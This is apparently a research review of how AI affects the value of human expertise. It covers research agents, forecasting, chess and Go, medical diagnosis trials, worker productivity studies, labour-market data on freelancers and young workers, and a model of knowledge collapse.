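In a later and much harder test from the same project, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. The unpublished papers' original authors graded the results and firmly rejected both.

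Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. But the people who graded the AI's papers had spent months on the same question, which is an advantage over anonymous reviewers, who are overworked and often disagree. The agents could program well enough to run experiments, but the experiments did not answer the question.

Choosing what to investigate is another part of research that a computer cannot mark. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' choices 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Wang (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models. Two scored about as well as guessing and one scored worse.

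These results suggest that models were poor at this in August 2026 and showed no sign of improvement by November, although their mathematics improved enormously in that time. The results don't show that the models' taste got worse. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 92 pairs would score between 40 and 60 per cent about 19 times in 20, so even the best model's original result is barely distinguishable from luck. Experts are far from perfect at it too, as 77 per cent leaves plenty of disagreement.

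Forecasting contests suggest that a need for judgement does not by itself stop AI from matching experts. Predicting an election or a court ruling takes judgement about messy evidence, but every question eventually gets a definite answer, which developers can use to improve their systems. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question from May to August, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

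AI systems also took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, according to the news agency AFP in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Anyone can enter the contest, and no AI had won it before. Forecasters were probably more exposed to competition from AI than most experts, because their predictions are scored. Investors and diplomats also make judgements about the future, but these are seldom scored.

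### Chess, Go and the value of a human partner

Narayanan ended a keynote lecture in July 2026 with a hopeful vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence". The best-known precedent is chess. In 1998, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. With them, the match ended 3–3. Kasparov (2010) explains in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that his advantage in calculating tactics disappeared because the machines did that for both players.

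In 2005 a website held a chess tournament open to any mix of people and computers. Strong grandmasters took part with computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers at once. Their skill at getting the computers to analyse the right positions in depth made up for their weaker chess. This was an early example of generalists with AI beating specialists with AI, but as the programs improved, the amateurs' contribution lost its value along with the grandmasters'.

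Simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose AI is right in a share *a* of cases. A person who checks its answers corrects a share *x* of its mistakes but wrongly overrules a share *y* of its right answers. Together they are right in a share

a(1 − y) + (1 − a)x

of cases. The person improves on AI alone only if *x*/*y* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). The table shows the result for an expert who corrects half of AI's mistakes and overrules one right answer in 20.

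| AI alone is right | AI and the expert are right | How many times larger than *y* must *x* be for the expert to help? |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81.5% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 9 |
| 99% | 94.6% | 99 |

The expert has the same knowledge in each row, but it greatly improves the results of a mediocre AI system and worsens those of an excellent one, unless the expert learns to intervene much less often. An expert who overrules the AI only in obvious cases can keep helping for longer as the AI improves, but will need to step in less and less often.

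*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments across many kinds of work. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when people were better than AI, and did worse than AI alone when AI was better. Combinations also did relatively well at creating content, such as text or images, and relatively badly at making decisions. Most of the experiments used older AI. Better AI would outperform people on more tasks, so adding people would make the results worse on more of them.

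Go is an Asian board game that is harder for computers than chess. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021 and found that players made markedly better decisions after AI had overtaken them. They improved by learning from AI, although their own expertise could no longer improve it.

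Superhuman programs also had blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It found that KataGo could fail to detect an opponent slowly surrounding a large group of its stones, a danger a human player would easily have seen. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned this tactic and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. A system that is better than every expert on average can still make mistakes that an ordinary expert would catch, and this matters more in surgery or aviation than in a board game.

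### Doctors, AI, and doctors with AI

Medicine has the most careful comparisons of experts alone, AI alone, and the two together. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff et al., 2025) tested 20 clinicians on 302 difficult cases from a medical journal. For each case, the clinicians listed up to ten possible diagnoses.

| Who made the list | Lists that included the right diagnosis |
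|---|---|
| Clinicians without help | 36% |
| Clinicians with a search engine and other usual resources | 44% |
| Clinicians with a medical AI model | 52% |
| The AI model alone | 59% |

AI helped the clinicians more than search engines did, but they would have done better to copy the AI's list. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, reported an even wider gap between AI and doctors. AI and practising doctors worked through 304 cases from the same journal step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. The AI system found the right diagnosis in up to 85.5 per cent of cases and the doctors in 20 per cent. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they could not look anything up and were mostly generalists, and the journal had chosen the cases for being unusual.

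In two trials, GPT-4 helped doctors more with treatment decisions than with diagnosis. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025) reports the treatment trial, in which half of 92 doctors were randomly given access to the model. Those with access scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without, and about as high as the model alone. They also took about two minutes longer over each case. In the same group's trial of diagnosis a year earlier, access to the model hardly improved doctors' scores, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than doctors without it. The doctors in that trial may have asked it narrow questions and discounted answers that contradicted their own.

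All these trials used written cases, in which somebody had already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) tested what happens without that step. In the study, 1,298 members of the British public read descriptions of medical situations and were asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The AI models alone identified a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35 per cent, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. Users left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several.

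Part of a doctor's expertise, then, is knowing which facts matter and getting them from a worried patient. A model that asked better questions might remove this advantage. The models in the trial were from 2024, and newer ones may already be much better at this.

AI improved clinicians' work in two large studies in real clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where an OpenAI model checked clinicians' decisions in the background and warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, though their patients were not significantly more likely to report recovering. In a Swedish trial of breast screening (Hernström et al., 2025), radiologists with AI found 29 per cent more cancers while doing 44 per cent fewer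 readings of scans.

Neither study tested AI alone, so they can't show what the clinicians added to it. But they show that how clinicians and AI work together matters. In Nairobi the AI interrupted only when it detected a likely problem, and in Sweden it selected which scans needed two readers. Both designs limited the demands on clinicians' attention, whereas the trials with written cases left doctors to decide when to consult AI and how far to believe it.

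### Who gains more, novices or experts

Early evidence suggested that AI helps novices most. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers at a software company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies. With the assistant, workers solved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained much more, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant performed as well as those with six months' experience without it.

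The assistant had learned from the company's best workers' conversations with customers. It passed some of these workers' tacit knowledge to beginners, which helps explain why the best workers gained so little. Their knowledge became less scarce, and they received no obvious payment in return.

Management consultants showed a similar pattern. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, had 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group do realistic tasks. On tasks within AI's abilities, using it raised the scores of below-average performers by 43 per cent and those of above-average performers by 17 per cent, which narrowed the gap between them. On a task that the researchers chose because AI would get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

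The evidence on software developers is less consistent. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui et al., 2025) combined experiments at three companies, covering nearly 5,000 developers. Those with an AI coding assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. But *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., 2026) examined code published up to the end of 2024 and found that beginners used AI more, while only experienced developers became more productive.

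Experts may gain nothing from AI when they work on something they know extremely well. In early 2025 METR asked 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on large software projects they had worked on for years, and randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that the programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. By early 2026 METR could no longer repeat the experiment reliably, because many programmers would not submit tasks they might have to do without AI. METR roughly estimated that AI now saved time for the programmers who had returned from the first study.

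AI that acts by itself may favour experts more than AI that only suggests the next line of code does. Sarkar (2025) found in *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* that companies merged 39 per cent more code changes after a popular programming tool made its AI agent the default. Experienced workers accepted the agent's code more often than beginners did, perhaps because they gave clearer instructions or planned the work before starting. This fits Ide and Talamàs's model, in which people with the least knowledge gain most from AI that only advises, while those with the most knowledge gain most from AI that works alone.

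These studies measure the speed or quality of people's work over weeks or months, and most of them used models that are now one or two generations old. A beginner who writes better replies with AI may not have learned to write them without it. The novices who gained most did a job where the right answer was usually somewhere in the company's records. None of the studies shows that AI lets a novice do the open-ended part of an expert's work, such as deciding which software a client needs.

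### Where people still steer

AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but in October 2026 the company said that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The figure doesn't measure how much those people did, since steering could mean redesigning a system or adding a sentence of instruction. Even a small contribution takes knowledge if the person has to understand the system to make it.

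People may also have to organise agents' work. *Organizing Intelligence* cites tests from 2025 in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, often because they lost information when passing work on or did not check it properly. OpenAI researchers have found that agents that train together easily end up working separately instead of dividing up a problem. However, developers may solve coordination sooner than research taste, because it can be easier to test.

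In mathematics, the part of the work done by people has shrunk within about a year and a half. In 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved the best known result on 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. It worked better when the mathematicians encouraged it, for reasons they don't understand. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. AI's advantage at that stage was that it could work in many areas at once. People chose the problems and set them up.

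By autumn 2026 the balance between human and AI contributions had changed. Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two different lines of thought, which already worked together in a simplified "toy setting", and then guided the work to a part of number theory where the same approach might apply. From there, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His employer makes Claude, so he has a reason to praise it, but he also had a strong reason to claim credit for such a famous proof himself.

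His account suggests that a specialist's contribution can be brief and still essential, because someone without deep knowledge of number theory could hardly have recognised the toy setting as promising. But the account does not show that specialists will stay essential. In August an Anthropic employee had simply asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but made progress on a related problem that specialists had worked on for decades. If future models can also choose the promising direction, specialists will contribute mainly by deciding which problems matter and by explaining the answers to each other.

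Scientists who work with physical experiments are in a stronger position. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and almost half used it every day. But about 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. The bottleneck is moving from the early stages of research to testing and checking.

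The scientists estimated the seven hours a week themselves, and they may be wrong, since METR's programmers misjudged both the direction and the size of AI's effect. The growing backlogs of untested ideas are probably more reliable evidence, because researchers can see them. For now, the backlogs make people who can run difficult experiments more valuable relative to people who can think of them. Biologists known for their ideas may find this change uncomfortable, even in a laboratory that is more productive than ever.

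## What pay and hiring show so far

An employer may know that AI can do part of an expert's work and still change nothing, because reorganising a firm takes time and money. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, pay and hiring have changed most for freelancers and workers under 26, while most established employees have kept their jobs and their pay.

### What each view predicts

Economists can measure experts' pay, the number of expert jobs and the experience premium, which is the extra pay that an experienced worker earns over a beginner. The main views about AI and expertise lead to different predictions for each:

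| View | Experts' pay | Experience premium | Number of expert jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI strips expertise of its value | Falls towards the cost of compute, perhaps after a temporary rise | Disappears | Unclear, as people may keep working for less |
| Generalists with AI replace specialists | Falls | Shrinks | Fewer specialists, more generalists |
| Automation changes which expertise is scarce | Rises where AI takes easy tasks, falls where it takes hard ones | Moves with pay | Moves the opposite way to pay, as it did for clerks from 1980 to 2018 |
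| Tasks depend on one another | Rises | Grows for people who can do the whole job | Depends on how much more customers buy |
| Experts know things that AI lacks | Holds or rises | Grows for tacit knowledge | Holds for senior staff, may fall for beginners |

The experience premium is probably the best test of these views. It should shrink if AI lets beginners do nearly the same work as veterans, and grow if AI leaves people with the parts of a job that need judgement. High pay among experts is weaker evidence. In several of the models, experts' pay rises until shortly before machines take over their last task, so the recent gains of American radiologists and top law firms are compatible with every row of the table.

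### Freelancers on Upwork

Upwork is an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers for short contracts in fields such as design, accounting and translation. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 freelancers who started at least one contract there in 2022. Their data cover 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They gave each field an exposure score, the share of its tasks that could be done in half the time or less with a language model, without loss of quality. Photography scores 0.02, accounting 0.20 and translation 0.80, the highest of any field.

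Siddiq and Zhang then worked out what clients go by when they hire:

1. They divided each freelancer's profile into four blocks. These are self-presentation (such as the title and list of skills), credentials (education, past jobs and portfolio), reputation (ratings and feedback on Upwork) and price (the posted hourly rate).
2. For each quarter, they used the blocks to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win.
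3. They repeated the prediction with all 16 possible combinations of blocks and averaged how much each block added. Statisticians call this average a Shapley value.
4. They compared how the results changed after ChatGPT in more and less exposed fields.

The table gives the change for the most exposed field relative to a field with no exposure:

| | All quarters since ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
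|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Weight of self-presentation, credentials and reputation together | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Weight of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Demand for strong profiles relative to weak ones | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Demand for expensive freelancers relative to cheap ones | −3.2% (could be chance) | −7.9% |

The study measures demand as the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts, so these percentages probably understate the losses. If a freelancer went from two contracts a quarter to 1.79, a drop of about 10 per cent, this measure would show a 7 per cent fall.

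The second row is weaker evidence about credentials than it seems. The four weights add up to predicted demand, so their total falls when demand does. A profile that says "legal translator" may predict fewer contracts because clients want fewer translators, even if they care as much as before about which translator they hire. The last two rows avoid this problem because they compare freelancers with one another. Those with strong profiles still win more work, but their lead has narrowed most in the exposed fields, and clients there have moved towards cheaper freelancers.

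Siddiq and Zhang call this commoditisation, meaning that buyers treat workers as interchangeable and choose on price. They think clients may expect AI to raise weaker freelancers to the standard of stronger ones, as the generalist view predicts. If clients had instead come to treat a high price as a sign of quality, demand would have shifted towards expensive freelancers.

The study uses profiles and hourly rates as they stood in March 2026, so it can't show whether freelancers cut their rates. It also leaves out anyone who joined after 2022 or closed their account before March 2026. If the people who closed their accounts were mostly those who had lost the most work, the true decline is larger than the study's estimate.

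### Translators

Translation has the highest exposure score in the Upwork study. The 7 per cent figure comes from a straight line fitted through all the fields, so translators' own losses may have been larger or smaller.

The kind of work translators do has also changed. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) describes the spread of post-editing, in which translators correct machine translations. Rajpal predicts that freelancers will lose skills this way, because they commonly lack the training that employers offer their staff. Rajpal also sees the same change among software developers.

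Upwork clients have been moving towards lower prices, although post-editors should be able to charge more if checking AI's work is scarce expertise. One possible reason is that clients who can't read the translation can't tell a careful post-editor from a careless one, so they have little reason to pay more for care. The exposure score also doesn't account for what a mistake would cost. Legal translation scores 0.80, although a wrong word in a contract can be far more expensive than one in a hotel brochure.

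Prospects may be better for freelancers who take on larger projects. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) draws on earlier research by Upwork, which found that simple jobs running an AI tool have become more common but pay less. Demand is growing for more complex services, including supervising, reviewing and correcting what AI produces. Upwork earns money from such contracts, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though falling pay for simple tasks is not good publicity for the company.

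### Danish employees

Danish records show almost none of this among employees. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots should matter most, including accountants, lawyers, journalists, software developers and teachers. Statistics Denmark linked the workers' answers to official monthly records of their pay and hours.

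Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. They also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not. They found no effect on earnings or hours by December 2024, and ruled out an average effect of more than 2 per cent. The result was the same in all 11 occupations they studied, and among people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains.

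Low use doesn't explain the result. About 43 per cent of employers encouraged chatbot use. Where an employer also provided its own chatbot and training, 93 per cent of workers had used one at work and 28 per cent used one daily. But most users put the time they saved into other tasks. Some of those tasks were new, and about a third of the new AI-related work was reviewing AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Teachers, for example, had to detect homework that AI had written.

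The gains may also have been too small to show up in pay. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reported an average time saving of 3 per cent. If workers received half of that as higher pay, their earnings would rise by 1.5 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from zero in the Danish data.

One finding supports the idea that AI helps people move into work they could not do before. Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation since 2022, especially into IT support and office work, which don't require formal qualifications. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other employees'. But people usually change jobs to earn more, so AI can't account for the whole difference.

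### How both results can be right

The Danish study compares the pay of AI users and non-users, so it would find no effect if AI lowered every accountant's pay by 5 per cent. The Upwork study compares whole fields, so it would detect a change that affected everyone in translation.

The data also cover different periods. The Danish records stop in December 2024, when most people used AI to answer questions or draft text. On Upwork, the effects were largest in the year from April 2025.

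Freelancers can also be hired for a single task, such as translating one document, and a client who finds a cheaper way to get the translation can stop hiring the next day. An employed accountant does many tasks, so an employer who automates one can fill the time with others. Danish labour law is probably not the reason the accountant is protected, since hiring and firing are nearly as cheap in Denmark as in the United States and most of the workers in the study negotiate their pay every year. AI may therefore lower the price of expertise sold by the task well before it affects salaries.

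### Young workers in American payroll data

ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, has monthly records that are more recent than the Danish ones. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses these records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, and its August 2026 version covers data through June 2026. The study ranks occupations by exposure to AI and divides them into five groups.

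The data show no sign of general job losses. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent from November 2022 to June 2026, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three, up from a shortfall of 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

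Employers created this gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in exposed occupations as in others. The gap is larger where people use AI to replace work. Anthropic publishes data on whether people hand tasks over to Claude or get its help with them. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly in occupations where users mostly get help.

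Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes for what people learn from books and courses and complements what they learn by practice. They found that employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, while employment of older workers grew faster in occupations that rely on experience. Only the second pattern holds after they account for how many workers have degrees. The results therefore give some support to the view that tacit knowledge protects experts, and weaker support to the view that textbook knowledge has lost its value.

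Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025) compares firms instead of occupations, using the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. It counts a firm as having adopted AI if the firm advertises for people to integrate generative AI into its work. In the first version of the study, junior employment at adopting firms fell by roughly 10 per cent relative to senior employment over six quarters, compared with other firms.

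The Danish study also compares firms, but with a different result. Denmark has the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not reduce that employment more than others did. A firm that recruits specialists to build AI into its operations is probably redesigning jobs, while one that encourages chatbots may only be giving its staff a new tool. Firms could also stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon. That would reduce young people's jobs at firms whether or not they had adopted AI, so comparing adopters with non-adopters would not show this effect.

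According to a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job adverts was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021. The 1.5 million figure depends on the old trend being the right comparison, and it includes the effect of anything besides AI that slowed office hiring after 2019.

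*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, finds that among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

### Pay and the experience premium

Pay in the ADP records has changed much less than hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay by age or exposure to AI. Starting pay rose slightly faster for older recruits in exposed occupations and showed no clear pattern for young ones. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in some of the most exposed jobs, such as finance and software.

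Under Autor and Thompson's model, pay should rise where jobs disappear and fall where many newcomers enter. Neither has happened on a noticeable scale. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over expert and routine tasks together, so that the effects cancel out, or that employers may be slow to change wages. The Census figures suggest another reason for caution. If firms hired half as many young accountants and the rest took worse jobs elsewhere, the average pay of young accountants could stay the same, even though those who weren't hired had lost a great deal.

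Some researchers do find lower pay. In a working paper described in IESE's *How AI is depressing wages and job mobility* (2025), José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín find that pay and movement between jobs have declined in the most exposed industries, especially for juniors. Edlich and Slok (2026) compare 321 occupations up to 2025 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo. They estimate that real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in the occupations that use AI most, with no effect on employment. The fall was 10.7 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter and undetectable for top earners.

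The largest drop in the Apollo figures, 24.3 per cent, was among service workers, whose jobs mostly depend less on AI than office jobs do. Part of that drop may be the end of the unusually fast pay rises that American service workers had during the pandemic. The figures may therefore be weak evidence that AI has so far spared the best-paid expertise, and weak evidence against the view that the most knowledgeable lose most.

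Employers' hiring thus favours experience, while Upwork clients have begun to give it less weight. This may be because experience is most useful inside an organisation. A senior employee knows the firm's systems, customers and past mistakes, and can take on whatever work AI doesn't do. A client who buys a single piece of work gets little benefit from that. If this is right, the generalist view fits markets for separate tasks, while the views that favour experts fit jobs that combine many tasks.

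### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

AI was not the only thing to change after 2022. Interest rates rose sharply, technology firms stopped a hiring boom, and many office workers continued to work from home. Any of these could have hurt young people in the occupations that AI affects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test the alternatives by comparing occupations that are similar in one respect or another. The table shows how far employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth:

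| What the comparison holds equal | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| How often job adverts offer remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates are the least convincing alternative explanation. The US central bank began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, but higher rates hit hardest in construction and similar work, where AI matters little. The measure of sensitivity to rates dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how rates affected software or consulting. But the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) conclude in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that rates affect overall employment but do not explain why young people lost out so much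 more.

Over-hiring explains part of the decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, had risen about 13 points above its pre-pandemic position by mid-2020 and fallen back to where it started by November 2022. It has since dropped about 17 points further, which a return to normal alone would not produce. The results also change little when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations or technology firms. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) lists earlier over-hiring and automation among the causes of falling white-collar employment but does not estimate how much each contributed.

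Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation. New staff may learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, which gives firms a reason to prefer people who need no training. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) analyse 243 million hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that moved to remote work, and the link between AI and junior hiring becomes much weaker once they allow for this. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply the same method to ADP's records, AI still predicts the fall. The results may differ partly because Lambert and Schindler define juniors by the seniority of the role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues define them by age. Remote work also can't explain why young people's employment has lagged in exposed jobs that are rarely done from home, such as bank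 teller and receptionist.

Controlling for education changes the estimate most, but economists can't easily say whether they should do it. No more than 35 per cent of workers have degrees in any of the least exposed occupations, so few jobs have similar levels of education but different exposure to AI. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, education is a rival explanation for the gap, and the smaller estimate, which controls for it, is better. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, controlling for education hides part of AI's effect. With all three factors included, the gap is 8 points with a margin of error of about 11, so it could be zero.

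ADP's payroll records contain too many large firms and office jobs to represent the whole country. From 2022 to 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in ADP's records but only 2.2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed occupations gaining young workers. In 2024 the Census Bureau also changed how it counts immigrants, which makes its totals hard to compare over time.

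AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in office professions, because the gap has outlasted the other shocks and is widest where people use AI to replace work. The size of the effect is uncertain, and the 19 per cent shortfall is better treated as an upper estimate of it.

### What forecasters expect

Some forecasts predict much larger effects than the data show. Amodei predicted in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years, while Acemoglu expects AI's effects to be modest. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, reports that Anthropic published three scenarios for American jobs in September 2026. The one-in-five loss would take four years.

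Losing one in five white-collar jobs would mean losing about 6.4 million by the Burning Glass count, or 1.6 million a year over four years. White-collar employment has fallen by about 200,000 a year since April 2023, for all reasons, so the losses would have to speed up about eightfold. That is possible if AI agents become much more reliable, but payroll records to June 2026 don't show it happening yet.

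However, these data are a poor guide to the effects of more capable AI. Most of them describe chatbots at a time when employers were still learning what to use them for. The exposure scores date from 2024 or earlier, so they miss tasks that AI has learned since. A calm period also does not rule out the sudden falls in pay that some of the models predict.

Because the ADP records separate workers by age, they may give an early warning if AI begins to replace experience as well as formal knowledge. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations is about 18 points at ages 22 to 25, 5 points at 26 to 30 and 1 point at 31 to 34, and the last two could be due to chance. If AI does begin to replace experience, the gap should spread to workers in their thirties. It could also spread because fewer young workers were hired in recent years and those groups are growing older, so researchers will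 have to check for that.

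## Whether people will still learn specialised fields

If employers hire fewer beginners, fewer people will get the practice they need to become experts. Specialised knowledge could then disappear while it is still useful, because AI would have removed the chances to learn it and much of the reason to try. *Borrowed expertise* (2026), an essay from the US think tank Brookings, argues that today's gains from AI come mainly from people who built their judgement before AI existed, and that too few people are being trained to replace them. Two junior analysts, one with AI and one without, may hand in equally good memos. The firm sees only the memos, so it may not notice that only the analyst who worked without AI got the practice a senior analyst needs to spot a flawed argument.

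Beginners may also choose output over understanding to advance their careers. According to *The AI Expertise Paradox* in Issues in Science and Technology, employers often treat early productivity, such as papers published or patients treated, as a sign of promise. A trainee who takes time to master the material can fall behind colleagues who let AI produce the results.

### How a society could stop learning

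Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how a whole society could stop learning even though everyone in it behaves sensibly:

1. A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. The second is worth nothing without the first.
2. People acquire both through the same effort. A doctor who works out what is wrong with a patient also learns something about the disease.
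3. The context-specific part is what rewards the learner. The general part adds slightly to what the whole community knows, but each person's contribution is too small to affect their own decisions, so nobody learns for its sake.
4. General knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear, and each generation has to make up the loss.
5. AI supplies context-specific knowledge directly. People then make less effort, and general knowledge shrinks.
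6. With less general knowledge, learning about a particular case pays even less, so the next generation makes less effort still.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure general knowledge by its precision, X, which is one divided by the variance of people's errors. The next generation inherits

1 / (1/(X + A) + Σ²)

where A is the precision that the present generation's learning adds and Σ² is how much the world changes in between. Suppose X is 4, learning adds 4 and Σ² is 1/8. Precision rises to 8, then falls back to 4 as the world changes, so knowledge holds steady. If AI halves what learning adds, the next generation inherits 3.4, and precision eventually settles at 3.1.

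That is the outcome if people cut their effort only once. Whether they keep cutting it depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for learning falls by 1 per cent. Knowledge can collapse completely only if this elasticity is above 4. Suppose that general knowledge is already scarce and its precision drops to a quarter of what it was. The chance of getting the general part of a decision right halves, and so does the reward for learning. Maintaining the lower precision takes one-sixteenth of the earlier effort. With an elasticity of 3, effort falls to one-eighth, which is more than enough to maintain that precision, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 5, effort falls to one-thirty-second, which is too little, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

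The next table gives an example with an elasticity of 5 and the same Σ². Without AI, people get the general part right 95 per cent of the time and the specific part 68 per cent of the time, and a decision succeeds only if both are right. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that each person's own effort adds very little to the 68 per cent. AI raises that figure, and the other columns show where society ends up after many generations.

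| Specific part right | General part right, in the long run | Decisions that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (no AI) | 95% | 65.2% |
| 71% | 93% | 65.3% |
| 73% | 88% | 63.7% |
| 75% | 79% | 58.7% |
| 76% | 0% | 0% |

A little help from AI makes decisions very slightly better, and more help makes them worse. The last small improvement in AI crosses what Acemoglu and colleagues call the complete-collapse threshold, beyond which general knowledge disappears whatever its starting level. Below the threshold, a society can still lose all its general knowledge if too little remains, and better AI raises the minimum needed to recover.

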